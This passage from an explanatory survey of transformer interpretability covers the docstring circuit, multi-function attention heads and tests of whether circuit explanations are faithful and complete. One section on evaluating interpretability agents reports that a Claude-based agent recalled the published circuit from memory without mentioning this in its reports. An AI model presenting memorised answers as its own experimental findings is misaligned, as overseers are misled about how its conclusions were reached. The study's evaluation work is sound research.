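A Python function's definition names its inputs, called arguments. Programmers often describe each argument in a docstring, a block of text just below the definition. In one common style, each description starts with ":param" and the argument's name, and the descriptions follow the order of the arguments in the definition, so the name after ":param" is easy to predict. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) traced how a small model with 32 attention heads and no MLP layers predicts this name. They found the task by searching code for places where this model predicted much better than a similar model with three layers.

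### Three methods for one task

Here is a simple example in the style of their prompts, which use random words for the names and descriptions:

```
def run(self, load, size, files, last):
    """example text
    :param load: window garden
    :param size: number paper
    :param
```

The next name should be "files", and the model got such prompts right about 75 per cent of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak considered three methods it might use:

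- *Following the definition.* The docstring has just described "size". Find "size" in the definition and output the name after it.
- *Counting lines.* This is the third ":param", so output the third argument. ("self" is a standard first argument that docstrings leave out.)
- *Excluding used names.* Output a name from the definition that has not appeared twice, preferring earlier ones. This resembles the way GPT-2 small avoids "John".

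All three give "files". Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model both follows the definition and counts lines, although either method would be enough. To study the first method alone, they added names to the definition:

```
def run(self, color, index, load, size, files, last):
```

Counting lines now gives "load", and excluding used names gives "color". Only following the definition still gives "files".

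On these prompts the model chose the right name 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing among the six names. The average logit difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong name was only 0.5, so the right name was about 1.6 times as probable (e^0.5, a geometric mean). Heimersheim and Janiak used batches of 50 prompts, so the 56 per cent could easily be several points off. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which reused the task, reports an accuracy of 60 to 65 per cent for the model.

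### Following the names through the model

To trace the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak made three corrupted versions of each prompt, replacing different names with random words. They inserted activations from the corrupted runs into the normal run and checked which insertions lowered the logit difference. They did this first for the residual stream at each layer and position, to find where the model needs the missing information, and then for each attention head, to find which heads move it.

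| Names replaced | Where the model needs the original information | Heads that move it |
|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | At "files" until layer 3, then at the last "param" | 3.0, 3.6 |
| "load" and "size" in the definition | At "size", then mostly at the comma after it, then at "files", then at the last "param" | 1.4, 2.0, then 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "load" and "size" in the docstring | At "size" in the docstring, then at the last "param" | 1.4 |

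Together with the heads' attention patterns, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" to "size" and copies information about it to the comma. Head 2.0 then attends from "files" to that comma and copies the information to "files". The position of "files" now also contains the name of the argument before it.
2. At the last "param", head 1.4 attends to "size" in the docstring, because "size" came right after an earlier "param". This is induction, and it brings the name of the last documented argument to the end of the prompt.
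3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 have a query at the last "param" that contains "size". It matches the key at "files", which also contains "size", so they attend to "files" and copy it to the output.

Heimersheim and Janiak call heads 3.0 and 3.6 argument movers, by analogy with the name movers in GPT-2 small. The argument movers attend to every name in the definition, but only about twice as much to the right one as to the others, which fits the small logit difference. The name "load" matters little in the definition and not at all in the docstring, so the model relies on one preceding name instead of a longer sequence.

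The induction step also needs an earlier head to record that "size" came after "param". Heimersheim and Janiak think this is head 0.2, but they are less sure of it than of the other heads. The three corruptions cannot reveal it because "param" stays the same in all of them, so the researchers had to replace "param" in a separate experiment and look through the attention patterns in layer 0. At one point they replaced it with "arg", which seemed equivalent, and got confusing results because head 0.2 treats "param" differently from "arg".

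Each route to the answer passes through three heads in series. The definition route uses 1.4, 2.0 and an argument mover, and the docstring route uses 0.2, 1.4 and an argument mover. Three layers should therefore be enough, although the similar three-layer model without MLP layers could not do the task. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLP layers can. Neel Nanda, who trained the models, suggested that the attention-only one may have had too little capacity or too little data, since only about 4 billion of its 22 billion training tokens were Python code.

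### Position from the causal mask

In the docstring, head 1.4 attends more to "size" than to "load". Simple induction does not explain this, because both names follow a "param" and should match equally well. The model needs information about which line is more recent.

Head 1.4 seems to rely little on positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, even though they are the obvious source of position information. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of "load" and "size" in the head's input, its attention barely changed. Swapping them for the whole lines also made little difference.

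They then looked at the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Head 0.4 gives roughly the same attention score to a given token wherever it attends from. Because softmax makes the weights add up to one, each token gets less weight as the number of visible tokens grows. The effect is clearest for the special token at the start of the text. If that token has score s₀ and all the others have score s, its weight at the nth position is

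weight = e^s₀ / (e^s₀ + (n − 1) · e^s)

As an invented example, if e^s₀ is ten times e^s, the weight is 10/30, or 33 per cent, at position 21 and 10/50, or 20 per cent, at position 41. The head therefore writes a smaller multiple of the same vector at later positions. A later head can use the size of that multiple as a measure of how far into the text a token is, even though head 0.4 does not compare positions.

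To test whether head 1.4 uses this signal, Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size". Head 1.4 then attended more to "load". This is good evidence that the signal from head 0.4 determines which line head 1.4 picks, at least in these prompts. The interaction between the two heads is an example of K-composition, since head 0.4 changes the keys of the two names.

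Other models can also get position from the causal mask. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models with no explicit information about position and found that they performed almost as well as standard ones (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022). They could still read position from the models' activations, and conjectured that the models estimate it from the number of earlier tokens. This would be impossible without a causal mask because, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains, shuffling the other tokens would not change the output at a given position.

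The causal mask may not fully replace positional embeddings, however. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small models on data in which the useful information tended to be at particular positions. With only a causal mask, the models learned to favour the beginning of the sequence but not other positions. Head 0.4's signal only has to distinguish an earlier line from a later one, which is easier.

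### One head, two attention patterns

Head 1.4 appears twice in the circuit. It acts like a previous-token head at the comma in the definition and like an induction head at the last "param". It copies information about "size" both times, but finds "size" in different ways.

To check that these really are different patterns, Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts consisting of the start token and then X, A, B, C, X. A, B and C are different words, and both Xs are the same token. From the last X, an induction head should attend to A and a previous-token head to C. What head 1.4 did depended on X:

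| X | Head 1.4 attends mainly to |
|---|---|
| "param", or a new line followed by six spaces | A |
| a comma | the comma itself and the last few tokens |
| "=" | the last few tokens, and less to "=" itself |
| most other words, such as "lemon" | the start token, which suggests that the head is inactive |

The head's behavior depends on more than the current token. When Heimersheim and Janiak replaced C with "=" in the comma prompt, the head seemed to switch to induction. They suggest this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token before the comma is not the argument's name.

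One QK circuit could produce both patterns because an attention score is a sum of terms. In simplified form,

score = match between the current token and the token before position j + preference for nearby positions

If the match term is large for "param" and small for commas, the same head will perform induction at "param" and attend to recent tokens at commas. This is only a possible explanation, and it does not by itself account for the effect of "=". Heimersheim and Janiak did not determine the mechanism.

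A follow-up study looked at what head 1.4 does on ordinary text and code. The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the training data and classified about 5 million rows of attention, each showing where the head attends from one position. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the attention. Most often, the head attended to the last few tokens. The next largest groups were rows where it was inactive and rows that fitted no category. At new lines indented by three or seven spaces, about 87 per cent of the rows fitted no category. In many of these, the head seemed to attend to an earlier line with a larger indent.

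The researchers then tested three behaviours on prompts designed to produce them. At the position where the head mattered, they forced it to attend only to the start token:

| Behaviour | Right token ranked first, normal | Forced | Probability of right token, normal | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indent | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

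Doing the same at other positions had little effect. The model therefore uses all three patterns, but the prompts were built to show them, so they can't be used to measure how much each one matters in ordinary code. Neither the original study nor the follow-up could explain how the head produces the different patterns.

The search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* found head 1.4 on the docstring task but could not separate the head's two functions, because it treated each head as a single unit and combined its outputs at all positions.

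### Two functions, or one that looks like two

A head is multi-function if no single rule describes what it does in every context. A head that appears in two circuits is not necessarily multi-function, because one general rule can produce behaviours that look unrelated.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, for example, is a negative name mover in the Mary and John task. On repeated sequences, heads of this kind lower the score of the token that would continue the sequence, and Olsson and colleagues called them anti-induction heads. McDougall and colleagues explained both behaviours by one rule, copy suppression. Nobody has found a comparable rule for head 1.4. It would have to explain why the head attends to A after one token and to C after another when the rest of the prompt is the same.

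Overlapping definitions can also make one function look like two. *The heads hypothesis* (2021), a study of the language model BERT, tested heads for several roles independently. On average, 70.9 per cent of the heads with a grammatical role also had a "local" role, such as attending to the previous token. Heads that linked a verb and its direct object often had both roles. Since the object often comes right after the verb, some of these heads may just be attending to a neighbouring word.

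Testing a head outside the original task can show whether its label is too broad. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help models interpret ambiguous words. In a 410-million-parameter model, these heads kept working when the researchers changed the word's position or part of speech. Heads in a 14-million-parameter model were much less robust, so they may do something simpler that happens to help with ambiguous words.

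Outside the docstring model, the clearest case of one attention head with separate functions may be a successor head, which promotes the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". *Successor Heads* (2023) found that one such head, 12.0, also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and promotes numbers greater than an earlier one. Promoting the next number and promoting greater numbers might be related, but completing acronyms is clearly a different task.

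### How common are multi-function heads?

Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features most strongly associated with each head, and inspected them by hand. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They also checked one of the other heads, 10.2, without the autoencoders. It helps copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Ablating it harmed both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. Head 10.2 is also one of the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. The 90 per cent figure is less certain than this example, because it depends on ten features per head and on a person's judgement of which are related.

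Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found an even more extreme result when he tested Mistral-7B on four novels. He divided attention into twelve operations according to where the attended token was, excluding attention sinks, the tokens that heads attend to by default. The median head's main operation received only 23 per cent of the remaining attention, and just one of the 1,024 heads came close to performing a single operation. But his categories are narrow. Attending to the current token, the previous token and tokens two to eight places back counts as three operations, so a head that attends only to recent tokens would seem mixed. When Oskin grouped the operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local.

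Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the OV circuit instead. They tested heads in six models for 20 relations between tokens, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and sorted the relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. A head counted as implementing a relation if it strongly promoted the right token for at least 15 per cent of the pairs tested. Of the heads that implemented any relation, the share that covered more than one category was:

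| Model | Heads in more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

These numbers suggest that heads in larger models are more specialised, perhaps because larger models divide the work among more heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, takes the opposite view, that larger models put more functions into each head. The numbers do not settle the question, because the models differ in more than size and the 20 relations cover only a small part of what heads do. Elhelo and Geva's method also ignores the QK circuit, so it would not detect the difference between head 1.4's two attention patterns.

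The follow-up study of head 1.4 proposes that heads take on several functions because this saves parameters. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) offers some support from a much simpler, one-layer model that learned several regression tasks at once. When the model had two heads for every task, each pair specialised in one task, but when it had three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both.

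One function can also be spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for attention layers that has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. About 25 per cent of these small heads each corresponded to several heads in the original model. For example, one that performs induction only for the word "you" was divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. If this is typical, whole heads are often the wrong unit for describing a function, because they can be too large or too small.

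### Parallel methods and small contributions

The docstring model spreads its computation across two methods, following the definition and counting lines, each of which could give the answer alone. The year-span circuit instead adds up many partial results. Unlike a pure backup, each docstring method can run even when the other is working.

If both methods add to the logits, they raise the same name's logit on ordinary docstrings and different names' logits on the altered ones. Suppose following the definition adds 2 to the logit of the name it selects, and counting lines adds 1 (the numbers are invented). On the simple prompt, "files" gets 3. On the altered prompt, "files" gets 2 and "load" gets 1, so the model is less confident and will make more mistakes.

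This may be part of the reason accuracy fell from 75 to 56 per cent. But the altered prompts also contain more names to choose from and look less like normal code, and Heimersheim and Janiak did not separate these explanations. They found signs that counting lines is less reliable and works in fewer cases than following the definition, but they did not trace the circuit for counting. Their corruptions leave the number of lines and arguments unchanged, so they could not have shown how the model counts. The published circuit therefore explains only part of how the model completes an ordinary docstring.

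Many heads make small contributions even within this one method. Head 0.5 has the attention pattern of a duplicate-token head, and patching it changes the logit difference by up to 1.1. But when Heimersheim and Janiak made it attend only to the current token, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. In this task, the head mainly transforms each token's embedding into a form that later heads use, so naming it after its attention pattern would misdescribe its role.

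Head 1.2 makes the argument movers less likely to repeat a name from the docstring, such as "size". At "size" in the docstring, the head divides its attention between the start token, the current token and the earlier "size" in the definition. At "size" in the definition, there is no earlier copy, so more of its attention goes to the start token. This difference slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring. Patching head 1.2 at those names lowers the logit difference by only 0.12.

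Some heads, such as 1.0 and 2.3, seem to matter only when most of the model is missing. Adding these two and head 0.1 to the eight-head circuit raised its accuracy from 42 to 58 per cent. Others work against the right answer, as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small. When Heimersheim and Janiak removed heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model, its accuracy rose from 56 to 72 per cent. They did not find out what these two heads normally do, or whether removing them would also help on docstrings written by people.

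## Tests of whether a circuit explanation is right

The docstring model did better at its task with two of its heads removed. A circuit can therefore perform well just because it leaves out parts that hurt performance, so it may not be a good account of the model. Wang and colleagues instead judged the Mary and John circuit by how closely it matches the whole model, including when the same heads are removed from both.

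### Three criteria

Let M be the whole model and C a circuit inside it. To run C alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, then measured the average logit difference, F(C). They set three criteria:

- *Faithfulness.* The circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness.* The circuit and the model still match after losing the same parts. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small. (C \ K means C without K.)
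- *Minimality.* Every part is needed. For each part v, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. In other words, removing v makes a difference once K is gone.

To show why faithfulness is not enough, they imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR gate. Either one can produce the answer alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does (the numbers are invented):

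| Removed | Circuit consisting of C₁ | Circuit consisting of C₁ and C₂ | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | – | 0 | 0 |

A circuit containing only C₁ would be perfectly faithful but would contain only half the mechanism. Removing C₁, as in the second row, leaves that circuit empty with a score of 0, but the model still scores 3, so the incompleteness score is 3. The larger circuit matches the model in every row.

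The same example shows why the minimality criterion is more complicated than removing one part at a time. Removing one part of C₁ from the larger circuit makes no difference, because C₂ still gives the answer, so the simpler test would reject every part as unnecessary. If C₂ is removed first, removing the same part of C₁ lowers the score from 3 to 0.

### How the name circuit did

The name circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. It also met the minimality criterion. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set K that gave the head an effect of at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, though some effects were not much larger.

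Completeness is harder to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, whole classes of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search that picked heads one by one to maximise the incompleteness score. The random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Without these heads, the circuit and the model behave very differently, so the circuit must be missing something that affects the answer. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

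*Interpretability in the Wild* also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. When the name movers are removed, for example, the model has backup heads that copy the name, and the simpler circuit does not. Under the greedy search, the full and simpler circuits did about equally badly. The full circuit's 13 extra heads therefore make it behave more like the model after simple removals, but not in the worst cases.

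### Three scores on three scales

For the year-span circuit, Hanna and colleagues report that 89.5 per cent of the model's performance remained when only the circuit received the real start year. The circuit did better than the full model on cutoff sharpness, scoring 8 per cent instead of 6. The score of −36.6 per cent in the reverse test is good evidence that the circuit is also necessary. Hanna and colleagues also tried other circuits of similar size and location, which performed very badly if they shared no heads or no MLP layers with the original. None of these tests checks completeness, because they never remove the same parts from both the circuit and the model.

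The eight-head docstring circuit has an accuracy of 42 per cent, about 64 per cent of the way from chance (17 per cent) to the full model's accuracy (56 per cent). With three more heads, the circuit reaches 58 per cent, which is one more right answer than the full model gave in a batch of 50 prompts. This is still well below the 72 per cent that the model reaches without heads 0.0 and 2.2.

It would be a mistake to rank the circuits by these percentages, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

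| | Name circuit | Year-span circuit | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Logit difference | Probability difference | Share of right answers |
| Whole model | 3.56 | 81.7% | 56% |
| Circuit | 3.10 | 72.7% | 42% |
| What replaces the other parts' outputs | Averages over sentences with three names | Outputs for the start year 01 | Outputs for a prompt with other names |
| MLP layers outside the circuit | Left on | Replaced | None in the model |

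A circuit can lose much of its logit difference and still get every answer right, so keeping 87 per cent of the logit difference is not the same as getting 87 per cent of answers right. The year-span test is also harder in one way, because the rest of the model promotes wrong years instead of contributing an average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven studies, including these three, and found that no two were the same.

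### Causal scrubbing and the induction circuit

A list of heads can be right even if the description of what they do is wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test the description as well. An explanation implies that some changes inside the model should not affect its behaviour, so the researcher makes those changes and checks. For example, if an explanation claims that a certain part detects whether a number is even, replacing that part's output with its output for another even number should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

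The Redwood team tried this on the standard account of induction heads and described the outcome in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They used a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers, and measured its loss at tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was normally 0.160. When they gave the two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, an unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. They scored each explanation by how much of this difference it recovered:

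loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the explanation) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The standard account of an induction head includes a separate claim about which information the head uses from each of its inputs. To test a claim, the team kept only that information in the input and replaced everything else in it with information from unrelated text.

| Claim | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The query uses only the current token | 51% |
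| The key uses only what the previous-token head copies from one position back | 79% |
| The value uses only the token at the attended position | 90% |
| All three together | 35% |

With all three claims in force, the loss would be about 0.194, closer to that of a model without working induction heads than to that of the normal one. The team then added what seemed to be missing:

1. Heads in layer 0 often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. Including the average effect of all the layer-0 heads raised the recovered loss to 62 per cent.
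2. Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens, so that the heads could match more than one token, raised it to 76 per cent.
3. Three layer-0 heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these and the previous-token head completely intact raised it to 91 per cent, but at the price of a vaguer explanation.
4. Treating those three heads as if they attended only to the current token made the explanation more specific again, and it still recovered 86 per cent.

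The standard account is therefore incomplete for this model, mostly because the queries contain more than the current token. The basic mechanism may still be right. Some of the researchers who had described induction heads guessed roughly the right percentage when the Redwood team told them about the experiment, so they evidently did not think their simple account covered everything. The corrected composition scores for another two-layer model also suggest that the account is incomplete, since two of its induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

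A high percentage is impressive only if the explanation rules out a lot. The claim that everything in the model matters would recover 100 per cent, because it permits no changes to the model. Full causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Can a program find the same circuits?

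If a circuit is really there, a search that doesn't depend on the original researchers' judgement should find it too. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this with its search program, ACDC, which deletes a connection if

D(M‖H without the connection) − D(M‖H) < τ

where H is what remains of the model M so far, D is the KL divergence between their predictions, and τ is a threshold that the user sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

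On the year-span task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68, and ACDC recovered all five component types in their circuit. On the name task, one ACDC run found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit.

That ACDC run missed the negative heads. At a much lower threshold, ACDC found them but also kept heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC maximised the logit difference instead of matching the model's predictions, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold. This is expected because removing a head that opposes the right answer improves that score.

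To compare settings, the researchers measured how well ACDC separates connections inside the published circuit from those outside it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly what guessing would achieve:

| What ACDC tries to do | Replacement outputs | Name | Year span | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model's predictions | From an altered prompt | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Improve the score on the task | From an altered prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
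| Match the model's predictions | Zeros | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The search results agree well with the published circuits under the right settings, but only about as well as guessing under some others. The search is therefore less independent than it seems, because someone has to choose the settings, and agreement with the published circuits is one reason to prefer the first row.

ACDC also makes the mistake that the completeness criterion is meant to catch. The researchers built a tiny model in which two heads feed an OR gate. ACDC tested the first head, found that the model still worked without it, and deleted it. The second head was then essential, so ACDC kept it and returned a circuit with only one of the two heads.

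A low score could also mean that the published circuit is wrong. The paper says that such circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and lack some important ones. The docstring circuit gives a reason to take this seriously. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested their list of heads but not the connections they proposed between them, because they had no software for it. Heimersheim later helped to test the connections with ACDC:

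| Version of the docstring model | Connections | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| The eight heads with all connections between them | 464 | −0.62 |
| Only the proposed connections | 37 | −1.6 |
| Circuit from ACDC, maximising the logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |

A negative average is compatible with an accuracy of 42 per cent, because the correct name is always compared with the highest-scoring wrong name and may score far below it when the circuit is wrong. But the proposed connections clearly omit much of what the model uses. ACDC's circuit had 79 per cent fewer connections than the full set of connections among the eight heads and matched the model much better.

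### The ablation is part of the question

Miller and colleagues kept the name circuit the same and varied the test to see how much the circuit's 87 per cent score depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of particular connections at particular positions, but they ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave "Mary" a larger advantage than the full model did. This result is awkward because ablating connections is the version of the test that best matches the circuit diagram. Scores were lower when outputs were replaced with those from a single other sentence rather than with averages, and when positions were ignored. Depending on the combination of choices, the score could be above 100 per cent or below zero.

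A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. In an invented example, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

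The example also shows how an average can hide large mismatches. In the real data, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The extreme scores probably come from prompts where the model hardly prefers either name, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. But the wide range in the middle half means the circuit often favours "Mary" by noticeably more or less than the model does.

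The docstring circuit was just as sensitive to how it was tested. It performed much better when Miller and colleagues replaced the other connections with averages than with outputs from another prompt. It performed badly when they kept its heads only at the positions in the published description, which suggests that these heads also contribute at other positions.

Miller and colleagues think the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so they do not conclude that one of these tests is right and the others wrong. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with three names keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so to pass, the circuit must also work out that the answer is a name.

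Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection seems necessary can depend on how it is removed. They use a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so the right circuit doesn't have to be guessed. One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its output is swapped with that from another input, because the position information stays intact, but essential when its output is set to zero, which destroys that information. ACDC had scored poorly on this model because it swapped outputs, while the list of correct connections it was graded against assumed zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the list that fits swapping, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

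A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the test. This makes the 87 per cent a weaker measure of quality, but the evidence for individual heads, such as the copying tests on the name movers, doesn't depend on it.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three yes-or-no tests:

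- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then |P(Δ > 0) − ½| should be smaller than a chosen tolerance.
- *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
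- *Minimality.* Removing any connection should matter more than removing one that is known to be useless. To get useless connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits written into the weights by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
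| Name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year span | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These standards are very strict. A circuit that always scored 1 per cent below the model would fail the equivalence test, although most researchers would be very happy with it. However, the tests assume that a circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against this, so a flawed circuit could pass if too few prompts are used.

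The name circuit's failure on Shi and colleagues' minimality test need not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because the two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first to bring out a head's effect. Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time from the otherwise complete circuit, so a connection that matters only when another is missing would look useless. They also tested connections instead of heads, and a necessary head can have unnecessary connections. For two of the circuits, removing 20 per cent of the connections made little difference to how well the circuits matched the model.

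Shi and colleagues also compared the published circuits with random selections of parts and concluded that the published ones are far better. The four circuits from trained models are therefore real approximations, but none is the cleanly separate mechanism that the word "circuit" may suggest.

### A circuit that beats the model

The tests so far used the kind of prompt on which researchers had found each circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the prompts for the name task so that the simple rule, which discards any repeated name, no longer gives an answer. In one version, a clause such as "Mary was happy" repeats the right name. In the other, a further sentence mentions Mary a third time, so that her name appears more often than John's. They ran the model and the published circuit on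 200 prompts of each kind:

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Wang and colleagues had already seen that repeating "Mary" makes the model perform worse. Surprisingly, it hardly affects the circuit's performance. A circuit that only followed the rule should fail when "Mary" is repeated, and a faithful one should get worse along with the model.

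Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test itself. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because "John" is the only repeated name in the original sentences. To run the circuit alone, the researcher replaces everything else with averages, including these heads' outputs at the second "Mary". This leaves John's repetition as the only one the circuit can detect, so it always avoids "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

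Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits contained all the heads of the original, with extra connections from the additional names. Their connections overlapped with the original's by 92 per cent for the prompts with two mentions of Mary and 85 per cent for those with three. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, which mostly keep their roles. However, one could not have predicted from the original diagram how the model would behave on these prompts, and it lacks the connections that make the model less certain.

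### Published circuits as an answer key

These circuits have become standard test cases for new methods, although they have known gaps. *MIB* tests how faithfully a method's circuits reproduce the model's behavior, rather than checking them against a published list. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of the model's parts by importance. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits behave like the model. Part of the test data is private, to stop researchers from tuning their methods to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods and leaving out parts whose measured effects are unstable both worked particularly well in a competition based on this benchmark.

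This avoids treating a human-made circuit as the truth, but it still relies on faithfulness. A small circuit containing only one side of an OR gate would score as well here as in the example with C₁ and C₂.

Published circuits raise a further problem when the researcher is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, that was assigned to explain what each part of a known circuit does. The agent could design prompts, inspect attention patterns and patch activations. The team ran it on six circuits, including the name and year-span circuits in GPT-2 small. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

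The agent often agreed with the human researchers. But when the team asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit, without running any experiments, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number. Its list of duplicate-token heads had mistakes, such as including head 2.2, a previous-token head. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so a reader of its reports might not have noticed that it knew the circuit.

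The team tested whether the agent was using its experiments by mixing scrambled results with the real ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70 per cent, then fell sharply. Memory alone would not have produced that fall. The steady accuracy below that point is harder to interpret, because the agent may have fallen back on memory or may have detected the pattern despite the noise.

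The human answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's name circuit a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks for a reasonable judgement.

The paper therefore proposes a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The team swapped the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and measured how far the model's predictions moved each time:

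distance between two heads = ½ (change after swapping QK + change after swapping OV)

The next test was whether heads in the same class are closer to one another than to heads in other classes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published classes of the name circuit scored 0.21, and random groupings of the same heads averaged −0.28. The human classification therefore reflects a real difference in how the heads work, though 0.21 is far from a clean separation. The measure shows only which heads are interchangeable, not whether the description of their shared job is correct.

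## Which findings hold in larger models

The largest model in the four case studies, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion, more than 500 times as many. Wang and colleagues listed this gap among the limitations of their own study. When researchers say that a finding carries over to larger models, they can mean any of four things:

- Larger models contain the same kinds of head.
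- Larger models do the task by the same algorithm.
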